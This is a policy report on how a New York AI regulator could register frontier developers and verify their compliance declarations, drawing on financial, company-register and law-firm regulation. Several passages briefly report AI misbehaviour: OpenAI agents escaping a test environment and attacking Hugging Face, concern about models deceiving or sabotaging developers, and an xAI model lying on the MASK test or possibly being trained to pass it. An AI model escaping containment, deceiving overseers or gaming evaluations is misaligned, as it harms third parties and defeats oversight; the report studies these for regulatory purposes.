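FinCEN had more success when it used other firms' records. Most unregistered money transmitters need a bank account at some point, so its analysts searched banks' suspicious activity reports for signs of them. They were doing this by 2004, and FinCEN set up a dedicated project after the attempted Times Square bombing in 2010. Officials used such reports in one outreach exercise to contact firms that appeared to be unregistered. BankersOnline's *SAR Data Assists IRS in MSB Registration Outreach and Education* reports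 that 238 of them, or 22.5%, either had registered already or did so after the contact. The method therefore produced many false leads, but following one up by letter costs little.

FinCEN did later enforce the registration requirement. Its *Enforcement Actions for Failure to Register as a Money Services Business* lists cases from 2010 onwards, and recent ones involve sizeable companies. Paxful, a cryptocurrency marketplace with more than 4 million users, registered in 2015 and then let its registration lapse for 974 days. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $3.5 million for this and other violations, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Imposes $3.5 Million Civil Penalty Against Paxful For BSA Violations*.

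In February 2025 FinCEN fined a unit of Brink's, the armoured car company, $37 million. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 NMLRA* (2026), a national assessment of money laundering risk, explains that Brink's had moved cash between third parties in ways that went beyond the exemption for currency transporters. Brink's therefore had to register, but it had not done so, even though it was a well-known company. A frontier developer that fails to register will probably also be well known and have legal advice that the definition does not apply to it.

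The register had 29,514 principal firms in December 2025. The U.S. Treasury still regards unregistered firms as an outsized risk, because a firm that skips registration is unlikely to follow the other rules.

### The British register of cryptoasset firms

FinCEN accepts whatever firms file. Since January 2020, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has vetted cryptoasset firms' controls against money laundering before registering them, so FCA registration works more like a licence.

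Most early applicants for FCA cryptoasset registration were unsuccessful. By January 2023 the FCA had approved 41 (15%) of the roughly 265 applications it had decided, according to Burges Salmon's *A tale of woe*. In the year to November 2024 only three of 32 applications succeeded, according to MLex's *Most cryptoasset providers are failing the UK registration regime, FCA says* (2024). But approvals rose by 59% in the year to June 2026, and most applicants now succeed, according to Investment Week's *FCA crypto registrations more than double ahead of landmark regulatory framework* (2026).

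Most of the early failures were withdrawals, so the failure rate does not show that 85% of applicants were unfit. The FCA's *Information on registration applications under 5MLD for the use of cryptoassets* (2022) lists common reasons for withdrawal, including missing information and the discovery that a firm did no business in Britain or fell outside the definition. Withdrawals by firms that never needed to register are not evidence of strict vetting. Even so, the regulator learned far more about the firms on its list than FinCEN did about those on its own.

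Britain is replacing this arrangement with full authorisation, which also covers consumer protection and financial resilience. Applications opened on 30 September 2026 and the new regime starts on 25 October 2027 (FCA, 2026). Firms already on the register must apply again, and overseas firms that serve British consumers will generally need authorisation too (Mayer Brown, *UK Cryptoasset Regime*, 2026).

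Vetting gives a regulator information only about the firms that apply, so the regulator still has to search for those that don't. In New York, vetting would also turn the register into the licence that the legislature chose not to create.

### Using cloud and chip records to find developers

AI officials have an advantage over FinCEN because large training runs are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers have used, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost around $140 million. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them but would still be an unusually large customer.

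A cloud provider knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long. It may not know whether the customer is training a model or using one to answer users' questions, so its records are better for ruling companies out than for proving that they exceeded the threshold. A customer that rented 5,000 H100s for 90 days could have performed at most about 4 × 10^25 operations, or twice that with less precise arithmetic. It could not have reached 10^26 operations on those chips alone, though it might have rented more from another provider.

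The largest developers often own their data centres, and some are cloud providers themselves. In those cases the chip seller is the better source, since it knows how many chips it shipped and to whom. Its records become less useful when buyers resell chips or rent them out.

New York's act places no duties on cloud providers or chip sellers, so DIGIT would need their cooperation or a new law. Either could follow a model from American banking. In April 2005, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they could reasonably insist that a money services business prove it had registered or show that it didn't have to. A cloud provider could ask the same of any customer renting more than, say, 10,000 chips, and check the answer against DIGIT's public list.

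DIGIT could start by listing the plausible candidates from public sources, since there are only a few and most publicise their models and fundraising. It could then compare the list with the register in January and write to each missing company to ask why it believes it is exempt. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate, or $365,000 for a full year. That is little for such a company, so the embarrassment of being publicly absent from the register may matter more.

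### Keeping the entries true

A register also becomes inaccurate if nobody checks it. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *FinCEN Continues to Face Challenges with Money Services Businesses* (2015) found about 5,300 apparent duplicates among 47,900 records in 2013, and 16,555 expired registrations on the public list in January 2015. One business, a market, had reported 823,563 branches. The law did not require FinCEN to check what firms entered, and FinCEN officials said they lacked the resources to do so.

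Some of the errors arose because firms understood the word "agent" on the form in different ways. In 2011 FinCEN wrote to 24,668 registered firms that had reported having agents. Of the 11,211 that replied, only 197 described themselves as principals, the kind of firm that has agents. A clearer question might have prevented these errors, but checking for dishonesty would not have.

The British company register had the same weakness on a much larger scale. For most of its history Companies House, the agency that keeps it, had to accept any properly completed document, even if its contents were false. In 2016 companies also began to file the names of their "persons with significant control", usually anyone holding more than 25% of the shares or votes. This created one of the first public registers of company owners, but Companies House checked almost none of the information in it.

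In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found more than 4,000 listed owners who were under two years old, including one who had not yet been born. That year a court convicted a businessman who had registered companies in politicians' names, without their knowledge, to show how easy it was. This was the first successful British prosecution for filing false company information.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House the power to query and reject filings from March 2024. The agency acted against more than 100,000 companies in 2025, according to its *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency* (2026). Solicitors Journal's *Progress in cleaning up Companies House* reports that the agency has removed 151,000 misleading company addresses since it gained these powers.

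Identity checks began on 18 November 2025. New directors must prove who they are before they take up the post, and new owners with significant control have 14 days to do so. Existing directors had until their company's next confirmation statement, an annual filing that confirms the company's details. People can verify themselves online for free, or through an authorised agent such as an accountant.

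Many companies were slow to comply. Companies House sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026, as Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reported after a freedom of information request. By 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements and another 11.4% were on what the agency calls a compliance or enforcement pathway, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). The agency had verified 12.18 million appointments.

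The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). That is about six corrections per thousand verified appointments. The figure counts only detected mistakes, which may have been mostly misspellings and old addresses, so it is a poor measure of how many false owners remain. Companies with something to hide are also less likely to have complied so far.

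The first convictions for acting as a director without verification came on 16 September 2026, with fines of £80, £166 and £307 before costs. The largest fine went to a man who had verified his own identity but had let an unverified colleague carry on as a director (Insolvency Service, *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House*, 2026).

Such small fines probably do not explain the high compliance rate. A company cannot file its confirmation statement until all its directors have verified their identities, and failing to file is an offence. Honest directors therefore have to verify their identities to complete a filing they already have to make. New York could copy this by having its portal reject a developer's quarterly risk summary until the developer's disclosure statement is current and its contacts have confirmed their details.

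### What identity checks miss

An identity check confirms that a person is who they claim to be, but not that they really own the company. Companies House's *Equality impact assessment for identity verification* describes the aim as confidence in the individual's "claimed identity". A nominee, who holds shares on another person's behalf, can pass that test with a genuine passport. To discover the arrangement, an official would need to see the private agreement between the nominee and the real owner, trace the money that paid for the shares, or hear from someone who knows.

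For AI developers, the more likely problem is ownership through layers of investment funds. If a foreign government puts money into four funds that each buy 4% of a privately held developer, it has financed a 16% stake, but no fund reaches the 5% at which New York requires disclosure. The developer may not know who finances the funds, so it could file an incomplete list in good faith.

New York's officials can't easily compare the list with a federal one. Since March 2025, only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States have had to report their beneficial owners to the federal government, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026).

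### Which facts an official can verify from a desk

| Fact | How to check it without a visit | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name and existence | The company register where the developer is incorporated | Very little |
| Office addresses | Letters, property records, the developer's job advertisements | Whether the important work happens there |
| Contact people | Call or write to each of them, and repeat every few months | Whether they can get answers from technical staff |
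| Revenue | Audited accounts; securities filings if shares are publicly traded | Which affiliates the developer has included |
| Owners | Securities filings, investors' announcements, foreign company registers | Nominees and the backers of investment funds |
| Training operations | Published model details, cloud and chip records | The exact total for a model near the threshold |

Desk checks work well for most of these facts, and DIGIT could probably complete them for the whole register in a few weeks. Ownership is harder to check, though false entries are more likely to result from obscure funds than from the developer lying.

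Training operations are different because they depend on what the company did, yet they determine whether it must register. FinCEN had a similar problem. Many firms are exempt if they handle no more than $1,000 a day for any one customer, and the 2005 auditors found this difficult to verify without an on-site examination.

The uncertainty hardly matters for a developer whose model took 5 × 10^26 operations, since any sensible estimate puts it over the threshold. But a developer that says it stopped at 9 × 10^25 could be over it too, so DIGIT should ask for the calculation in writing, including the number of chips, the running time, and any reinforcement learning or artificial training text left out of the total. If the answer depends on training logs that only the developer holds, officials will have to see the logs or rely on the developer's account.

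## Writing the compliance declaration and choosing who signs it

Officials will learn from New York's register who a developer is, but not whether it follows its own safety framework. If DIGIT decides to require a signed statement about that, it can model the statement on the two compliance filings that its parent, the Department of Financial Services, already collects each year from companies it supervises. Part 504 of the department's regulations requires banks, money transmitters and cheque cashers to report on the systems they use to spot suspicious transactions and to block payments to people under sanctions. Part 500 requires nearly every company with a licence from the department, including insurers and mortgage lenders, to report on its cybersecurity.

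### What the company declares

The department wrote the standards for both filings itself. Under Part 504, a bank must base its monitoring system on an assessment of its own risks, test the system before and after switching it on, and document the patterns that trigger an alert. Because each bank chooses its own patterns, two banks can run quite different systems and both truthfully declare compliance, but a bank that never tested its system can't.

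Part 500 is more specific in places. With some exceptions, it requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). An examiner can check that part of a declaration by watching an employee log in. A regulator can instead ask companies to declare only that a document exists, as England's regulator of solicitors did in 2020 with law firms' risk assessments.

The declaration's wording determines what the regulator would have to prove. A Part 504 filing is due on 15 April each year. According to JD Supra, its signers certify that they have reviewed the documents and reports they needed, that they have taken "all steps necessary" to confirm that the systems comply, and that, to the best of their knowledge, the systems do comply.

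The last statement looks weak because a signer who knows nothing can make it honestly. The second partly makes up for this. Suppose a bank's monitoring system has ignored one branch's transactions for a year without any director knowing. The directors sincerely believed that the system complied, but if nobody had asked whether all the branches were connected to it, they had not taken all the steps necessary to confirm that.

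The department's harsher first draft, from December 2015, required the chief compliance officer to certify compliance and referred to criminal penalties for a false filing. After banks objected, the department dropped both and added the words about the signers' knowledge, according to Mondaq.

The department rewrote the Part 500 declaration in November 2023. Companies used to certify that their cybersecurity programme complied as of a given date, to the best of the signer's knowledge. They now certify that they "materially complied" during the whole previous calendar year, and they must base this on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate it. Under the old wording, a company that had no multi-factor authentication from January to November could install it in December and sign. Such a company could not properly sign now, although "materially" leaves some room to argue about small or brief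 lapses.

### Who signs

For its Part 504 filing, a bank can either adopt a board resolution signed by every director or have its senior officers make the finding (WilmerHale, 2016). According to Crowell & Moring, the department wanted senior people to sign because its investigators had found weak monitoring systems and blamed "a lack of robust governance, oversight, and accountability at senior levels".

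A compliance officer usually knows where the gaps are but may not control the money to close them. Directors control the money but may know little about the systems, and when twelve of them sign, each can assume that another one checked. The 2023 version of Part 500 deals with this by requiring both the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer to sign. The security officer can refuse to sign until the chief executive pays for a repair, and the chief executive has a reason to listen even if no personal fine is at stake.

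The same pairing would suit an AI developer, with the head of safety added for statements about testing. Developers do not seem to assign responsibility this way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to satisfy California's law, names a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as the party responsible for compliance in the United States. The framework mentions people who could sign, including a chief information security officer, a chief compliance officer and a head of preparedness, but their role there is to propose changes to the text.

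### The records behind the signature

Under both regulations, a company must keep the supporting records for five years and show them to the department on request. These include records of the weaknesses it found and what it did about them. An examiner can pick a sentence in the filing and ask to see the document the signer relied on for it.

For a developer, those documents might include dated test results, logs of who had access to model weights, minutes of the meeting that approved a release, and a list of each time staff departed from the framework. It would help to record who in the company vouched for each line of the declaration. A chief executive can't personally inspect an access log, so in practice they rely on colleagues' statements when signing, and an official investigating a false declaration will want to know whose statement was wrong.

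A developer that assembles this file before signing may discover its own mistakes, while one that waits until an official asks will probably assemble a file that supports whatever it has already said.

### Admitting partial compliance

Until 2023 the department told companies not to certify under Part 500 unless they complied with every requirement that applied to them. A company with one known gap on the due date could either file a false certification or miss the deadline, and officials could notice a missing filing much more easily than a false one.

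A company that did not materially comply can now file an acknowledgment of non-compliance instead. It identifies each section it failed to comply with, describes the nature and extent of each failure, and either gives a timetable for fixing it or confirms that it has been fixed. The same two people sign the acknowledgment. Part 504 has no equivalent form. A bank must document any area that needs material improvement and its plans for fixing it, but it keeps that record in-house until an examiner asks for it.

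Unlike a certification, the acknowledgment gives a supervisor a list of problems from the people who know most about them. A company could report the same gap every April with a new repair date, but officials can deal with this by comparing each year's filing with the last. A company may also worry that the department will use the list to bring a case against it. That worry is harder to overcome, and officials can probably do so only by treating companies that admit a gap visibly better than companies that hide one.

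OpenAI has already promised to write and carry out a remediation plan if its yearly review finds that it has not adhered to the EU's code of practice. The passage containing this promise has no equivalent for California.

### Three certifications that proved false

Robinhood Crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a share-trading app, certified compliance with both Part 504 and Part 500. The department's examiners found that it had too few compliance staff and still monitored transactions by hand, which could not keep up with its volume of business. Its cybersecurity policies also had gaps. The department concluded that the company should not have made either certification. In August 2022 the company agreed to pay $30 million and hire an independent consultant.

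Residential Mortgage Services certified its cybersecurity compliance for 2019. During a routine examination in 2020, officials learned that an intruder had broken into an employee's email account in March 2019. The account held mortgage applicants' personal data, but the company had not investigated whose data was exposed or reported the breach. It also had not comprehensively assessed its cybersecurity risks. It paid $1.5 million in March 2021.

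In 2020, an intruder got into a mailbox at the vision insurer EyeMed that contained about six years of customers' data. Nine employees shared the mailbox's login details, and the company had not finished introducing multi-factor authentication for email. EyeMed reported the breach, and the investigation that followed showed that it had wrongly certified compliance for several years. EyeMed paid $4.5 million in October 2022.

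Examiners discovered two of the false certifications, and an intruder indirectly exposed the third. Nothing in the text of the filings revealed that they were false. Other false certifications have presumably gone undiscovered, so these cases don't show how often companies certify falsely. They also don't show how large the penalty for a false certification alone would be, because each penalty also covered the underlying failures.

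They do show the value of a standard that the regulator wrote. Once examiners knew that nine people shared a login, EyeMed could hardly argue that it had restricted access as the rules required.

### When the developer writes the standard

Like New York's act, California's SB 53 requires each large developer to follow a framework that it wrote itself and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

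The ban on false statements does not apply to a statement that the developer made both in good faith and reasonably in the circumstances. Suppose a developer relies on its testing team's word and announces that it tested a model for every risk in its framework, but the team had skipped one. The announcement is false, but the exception may protect it if the developer had no reason to doubt the team. The exception would not protect an executive who sincerely believed the announcement without checking with anyone.

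The exception covers only the statement. Skipping a test that the framework required is still a separate violation. In practice, whether the developer broke its framework and whether its statement was false often both depend on how the framework is read. A developer accused of a violation can argue for a different reading, and if that reading is reasonable, it may have neither broken the framework nor made a false statement. Because the developer wrote the framework, it can benefit from its own vague wording.

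### GPT-5.3-Codex and the word "ambiguous"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged their work. It alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke SB 53.

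OpenAI disagreed with the watchdog about what its framework required. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI described the framework's wording as "ambiguous" in the technical report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had meant to require the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

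The company also conceded in the report that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies. Some of the report's evidence points the other way. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. A model can improve without crossing a threshold, but OpenAI had not published one that anyone could compare the results with.

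The two sides agreed on most of the facts. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that such monitoring would not be an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal use. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it complied. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

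OpenAI's explanation may well be sincere, but the company published the clarification together with the model, when it already knew which reading would let the release go ahead. A regulator could reduce such disputes by requiring developers to file any interpretation of their frameworks before relying on it. Otherwise a court has to settle the question, and it is not clear that this dispute will reach one. The California attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

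The same safeguard came up again in July, after experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment in large-scale internal use.

### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the second framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. For most of these categories, it describes three tiers of increasing danger.

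The Midas Project found no tiers in the reports for OpenAI's next releases, a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, confirmed that the reports did not mention the tiers or contain sections for the four categories. OpenAI again replied that it was confident it complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements.

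The allegation is stronger for some categories than others. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so a missing tier is not necessarily a broken promise. Its framework sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But OpenAI also wrote, without that qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It wrote, also without it, that it documents the results of its risk assessments in a report on each model. If it made that estimate for Astra, an official could reasonably ask where the results are.

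California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. The suit makes two claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

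### Why two frameworks make a declaration hard to disprove

OpenAI states that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and that they may define catastrophic risk differently. Suppose the company declares, "We assessed GPT-6 Astra in accordance with our safety framework." OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, under the Preparedness Framework. A reader could guess that this corresponds to Tier 3 in the newer document, because both describe a model that can carry out advanced attacks on its own. The reader could not match levels this way for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has no category by that name, according to the Midas Project, although it does cover a model's ability to improve AI systems, which is part of the same risk.

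The declaration could therefore be true of one framework and false of the other. The developer may tell a critic who finds a breach of the Preparedness Framework that it is not the legal document, and tell one who finds a gap in the legal document that the real assessment is in the Preparedness Framework.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has two documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary policy it had followed since 2023. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached.

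Companies can have good reasons for this. A research team, for example, may want to revise its internal policy without asking lawyers whether each change creates a liability. DIGIT does not need to forbid the practice. It could require the declaration to name one document, with its version and date, and to list any other policy the developer relied on to comply with that document. If the developer used a rating from another framework, it would have to state which tier that rating corresponds to.

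### A weak and a strong sentence about model security

A declaration can be precise about model security because much of it consists of ordinary controls that computers record, but current statements are loose. OpenAI writes that it encrypts model weights, monitors them continuously and restricts access to them. It lists multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person and detailed logs only as examples of how it restricts access, so it does not clearly commit to any of the three. It also writes that the granting of access to model parameters "may be monitored and logged", which does not commit it to doing either.

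A weak declaration might read:

> We protect our unreleased model weights with appropriate security measures, such as access controls and monitoring.

An official could disprove this by showing that the company had almost no security, or that its own experts had told management the measures were inadequate. Even a theft would not disprove it, since thieves sometimes defeat good security, and the company could defend nearly any set of measures as appropriate for its circumstances.

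A stronger version covers less ground:

> From 1 January to 31 December 2027, every copy made of the unreleased weights of the models in Annex A had prior approval from two people named in Annex B and appears in a log that we have kept, except for the cases in Annex C.

A single copy with only one approval would prove this sentence false, unless the company had listed that copy in Annex C. So would a missing week in the log, or a set of weights on a machine with no matching log entry. An engineer could disprove it by testifying that she had copied the weights for a colleague without asking anyone. The log alone can't prove the sentence true, because an unlogged copy would not be in it. Officials would have to compare the log with independent records, such as those of the storage system.

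The sentence is also strict, because a hacker's copy would make it false even if nobody at the company knew about the theft. It would be reasonable to let the signers add that they know of no other exceptions after carrying out a described list of checks, as Part 504 roughly does. If a hidden theft were later discovered, the good-faith exception would probably protect a company that had made the checks, but not one that had skipped them.

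The annexes should go to DIGIT in confidence, because a public list of the people who can approve copying the weights would be useful to a spy.

### Whether strict wording leads companies to promise less

A developer that must declare its compliance with two-person approval could delete that requirement from its framework. The law allows this, and the developer's lawyers might recommend it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, yet it made fewer firm commitments in the document the state could enforce than in the one it couldn't, which suggests that enforcement does lead developers to commit to less.

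Other retreats are weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment in its voluntary policy to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher recounts that the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, blamed competitors who were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it had created great pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Firm promises can thus be hard to keep even when no regulator enforces them.

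In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to coding models, but anyone could see the conflict because the framework gave a number. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. It may have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it to pass the test, and an official could not tell which from the declaration alone.

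The state can stop companies from lowering their promises by setting a minimum, as New York did for banks. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision and companies do not choose the rules their auditors apply. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies by their spending, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to fix the best standards. His point is persuasive for tests of dangerous capabilities, but much less so for two-person approval and access logs, which banks and other companies have used for decades. In August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself had asked the state to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards.

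New York requires developers to publish and justify material changes to a framework within 30 days, which partly solves the problem because they can't weaken a commitment unnoticed. Letting developers declare partial compliance would also help, because they have less reason to delete an ambitious commitment if they can report that they fell short of it.

Strict wording would do the most harm where the science is immature. If DIGIT required a developer to certify that the risk of losing control of a model was below a stated level, the signers would be vouching for a figure that nobody knows how to measure. They could still certify which tests staff ran, which version of the model they tested, what the results were and who approved the release.

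## What inspectors found after firms had declared themselves compliant

A regulator would have to collect the same declaration from a whole industry, then inspect the firms that made it, to find out how often companies certify falsely, as the three New York firms did. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates law firms in England and Wales, has done roughly this twice, first with firms' anti-money-laundering controls and then with their websites. Norway's environmental agency ran a smaller but better-designed test.

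All three exercises turned up more faults than firms had admitted to. It is harder to say how many of the firms were lying.

### What the law firms declared

Since 2017, British law has required many law firms to keep a written assessment of how criminals might use them to launder money. The duty covers firms that do riskier work, such as buying property for clients or setting up companies. The assessment must consider the firm's clients, services and transactions, the places it deals with, and whether it meets clients in person or works remotely.

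In March 2019 the SRA asked 400 firms to send in their assessments. All replied, but 83 (21%) were non-compliant. Of these, 43 had left out required subjects and 40 had sent the wrong document, such as an assessment of a single client. The SRA was also concerned that 135 of the assessments (38%) were recent. Some firms may have been updating an older assessment, but others may have written one only because the SRA asked for it.

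The SRA then wrote to about 6,500 more firms in December 2019 and gave them until the end of January to declare that they had a compliant assessment. According to Legal Futures' *SRA writes to 6,500 firms over AML assessments*, firms did not have to send the assessment itself. The SRA left out the 400 firms it had already contacted and 100 large firms that it supervised through dedicated managers.

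It was strange that the SRA did not ask for the document, because one firm in ten had sent the wrong thing when asked for it in the March exercise. A compliance officer at such a firm could mistake another document for the assessment and sincerely declare that the firm had one. If the first 400 firms were typical, about 650 of the 6,500 would have been in that position, and another 700 would have had an assessment with gaps. The true numbers were probably lower, because the SRA had since published guidance, checklists and a template.

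A significant number of firms still had not made their declarations by April 2020, and the pandemic then delayed the SRA's reminders, according to Legal Futures' *SRA fines six firms for failing to provide AML compliance declaration*. The SRA's *Our Anti-Money Laundering work* (2021) records that 63 firms, about 1%, failed to respond despite repeated reminders. The SRA fined six firms £800 each, plus £600 in costs, for declaring more than a year late.

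In the year to April 2022, the Solicitors Regulation Authority issued 26 fines over missing declarations, according to its *Anti-Money Laundering annual report 2021-22*. Such cases are easy to prove because the regulator only has to check whether it received a declaration. Finding out whether the firms that replied had told the truth took much more work.

### What the SRA found when it read the assessments

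In the year to April 2021, the SRA examined 143 assessments in desk-based reviews and judged 60 of them (42%) compliant. The report for the following year and the SRA's *Anti-Money Laundering Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) also count the firms that could not produce an assessment.

| | Year to April 2022 | Year to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms asked for their assessment | 224 | 833 |
| Compliant | 113 (50%) | 385 (46%) |
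| Partly compliant | 91 (41%) | 357 (43%) |
| Not compliant | 16 (7%) | 72 (9%) |
| Firm provided none | 4 (2%) | 19 (2%) |

The SRA's headline figures are slightly higher, at 51% and 47% compliant, because the SRA excludes firms that provided no assessment. The equivalent figure for the year to April 2024 was 43%.

The clearest false declarations came to light in the year to April 2022. Several firms had confirmed that they had a compliant assessment but wrote one only after the SRA asked to see it.

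Inspectors also found that one firm had no written assessment from 2017 to 2023. It agreed to pay £22,345 for this and other failures. The 2020 declaration did not prompt the firm to write an assessment, regardless of whether or how it replied.

Results have since improved. *AML compliance improving but solicitors still fined £2.6m* (Rose, 2026) reported that 60% of assessments were compliant in the year to April 2026 and that only six firms had no assessment. The SRA thought that its supervision and guidance had helped, which is plausible, since it carried out a record 966 compliance checks that year. It may soon lose this role, as a bill to move anti-money-laundering supervision of law firms to the Financial Conduct Authority passed its second reading in the House of Commons on 10 November (RUSI, *Same Risk, Different Letterhead?*, 2026).

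### Why this is not the rate of false declarations

The table shows that in the year to April 2025, about 2% of firms had no assessment, 11% had either none or one that the SRA judged non-compliant, and 54% fell short in some way. The last figure does not mean that half of the firms lied, because a firm that covered four subjects well and the fifth badly might belong only in that group, and its compliance officer may well have believed the declaration.

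The SRA also chooses many of the firms it inspects because they seem risky, so its findings can overstate non-compliance across the industry. Suppose that 6,000 firms make a declaration, and that 70% of the 5,000 ordinary firms and 30% of the 1,000 risky ones have a compliant assessment. Overall, 3,800 firms (63%) comply. If inspectors check 600 risky firms and 200 ordinary ones, they will find 180 + 140 = 320 compliant firms, or 40% of those checked. That figure is accurate for the inspected firms, but applying it to the whole industry would put the failure rate at 60% instead of 37%.

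The time between the declarations and the inspections makes the comparison even less exact. Firms must update their assessments when the law or their business changes, so an assessment that was compliant in January 2020 could be inadequate by 2025. The group of supervised firms has also changed. The SRA supervised 6,516 firms for compliance with money laundering rules in April 2021 and 5,569 four years later, and any that opened after the exercise never made the declaration.

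The SRA's standards seem to have changed too. In March 2019, 79% of firms passed. After a public warning, a free template and a compulsory declaration, the pass rate in desk reviews was 42%. The SRA probably picked riskier firms the second time, read their assessments more strictly, or labelled as "partly compliant" some that it would previously have passed, since firms can hardly have become so much worse at writing risk assessments in two years.

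One bias works in the opposite direction. A firm with no assessment can write one between receiving the SRA's request and answering it. If nobody notices the date, the SRA will record that the firm had an assessment all along. Inspectors may therefore have missed some of the worst declarations.

In the year to April 2025, 448 firms, or 8% of those the SRA supervised, had an assessment that fell short or none at all. That share is a lower limit because it assumes that every firm the SRA did not check had a perfect assessment. The real share was almost certainly higher, and it would be surprising if the 2020 declarations had been much more accurate.

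Officials in New York should not have to estimate, because their register will be short enough for them to check every declaration.

### The website declarations

The SRA's second exercise is a cleaner test because the firms it checked had declared themselves compliant, and anyone could verify this online. Since December 2018, law firms have had to publish prices and descriptions for certain common services, such as conveyancing (the legal work of buying a home), along with their complaints procedure. They must also display a clickable logo confirming that the SRA regulates them.

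The SRA's *Checks reveal law firms need to do more to comply with transparency rules* reports that, in early checks of a random sample that included 447 working websites, 25% of firms complied fully, 58% partly and 17% not at all.

In 2021 the SRA required 4,000 firms to declare whether their websites complied, and most said they did. When the SRA (2023) checked a sample of the firms that had declared full compliance, it found that as many as two-thirds were not fully compliant. That leaves perhaps a third in full compliance, compared with a quarter of the earlier random sample. The rules had grown since that earlier sample, because the logo became compulsory only in November 2019, and a firm could fail over a single missing item. Even so, the SRA had learned very little from a firm's declaration that it complied.

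Firms also had some warning. In August 2022 the SRA's notice *Transparency rules* (2022) announced checks on all law firm websites, including those of firms that had declared full compliance. The Law Society of Ireland reported that by December an initial review of 500 websites had found that compliance was still low.

Most of these firms were probably not lying, since the regulator could easily check a claim about a public website. The SRA pointed to a gap between what firms thought the rules required and what they did require. Some had published prices but no information about complaints. Others had covered only some of the services the rules apply to, or had installed the logo incorrectly, so its link did not work. Some firms told the SRA's researchers that they found it hard to know how to set out prices.

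The Law Society of Ireland described growing frustration within the SRA and little patience for the argument that the rules were hard to understand. Paul Philip, the SRA's chief executive, wanted tougher enforcement partly because these firms had already declared that they complied.

Some firms also seem to have known they had gaps. In a 2022 survey of 274 regulated firms, only 42% of those offering the relevant services said they published all the required price information. Price information is only one part of the rules, so presumably no more than 42% would have claimed full compliance, yet most firms had claimed it to the SRA a year earlier. The two groups of firms were not identical, but people may be franker with a researcher than with a regulator that can fine them.

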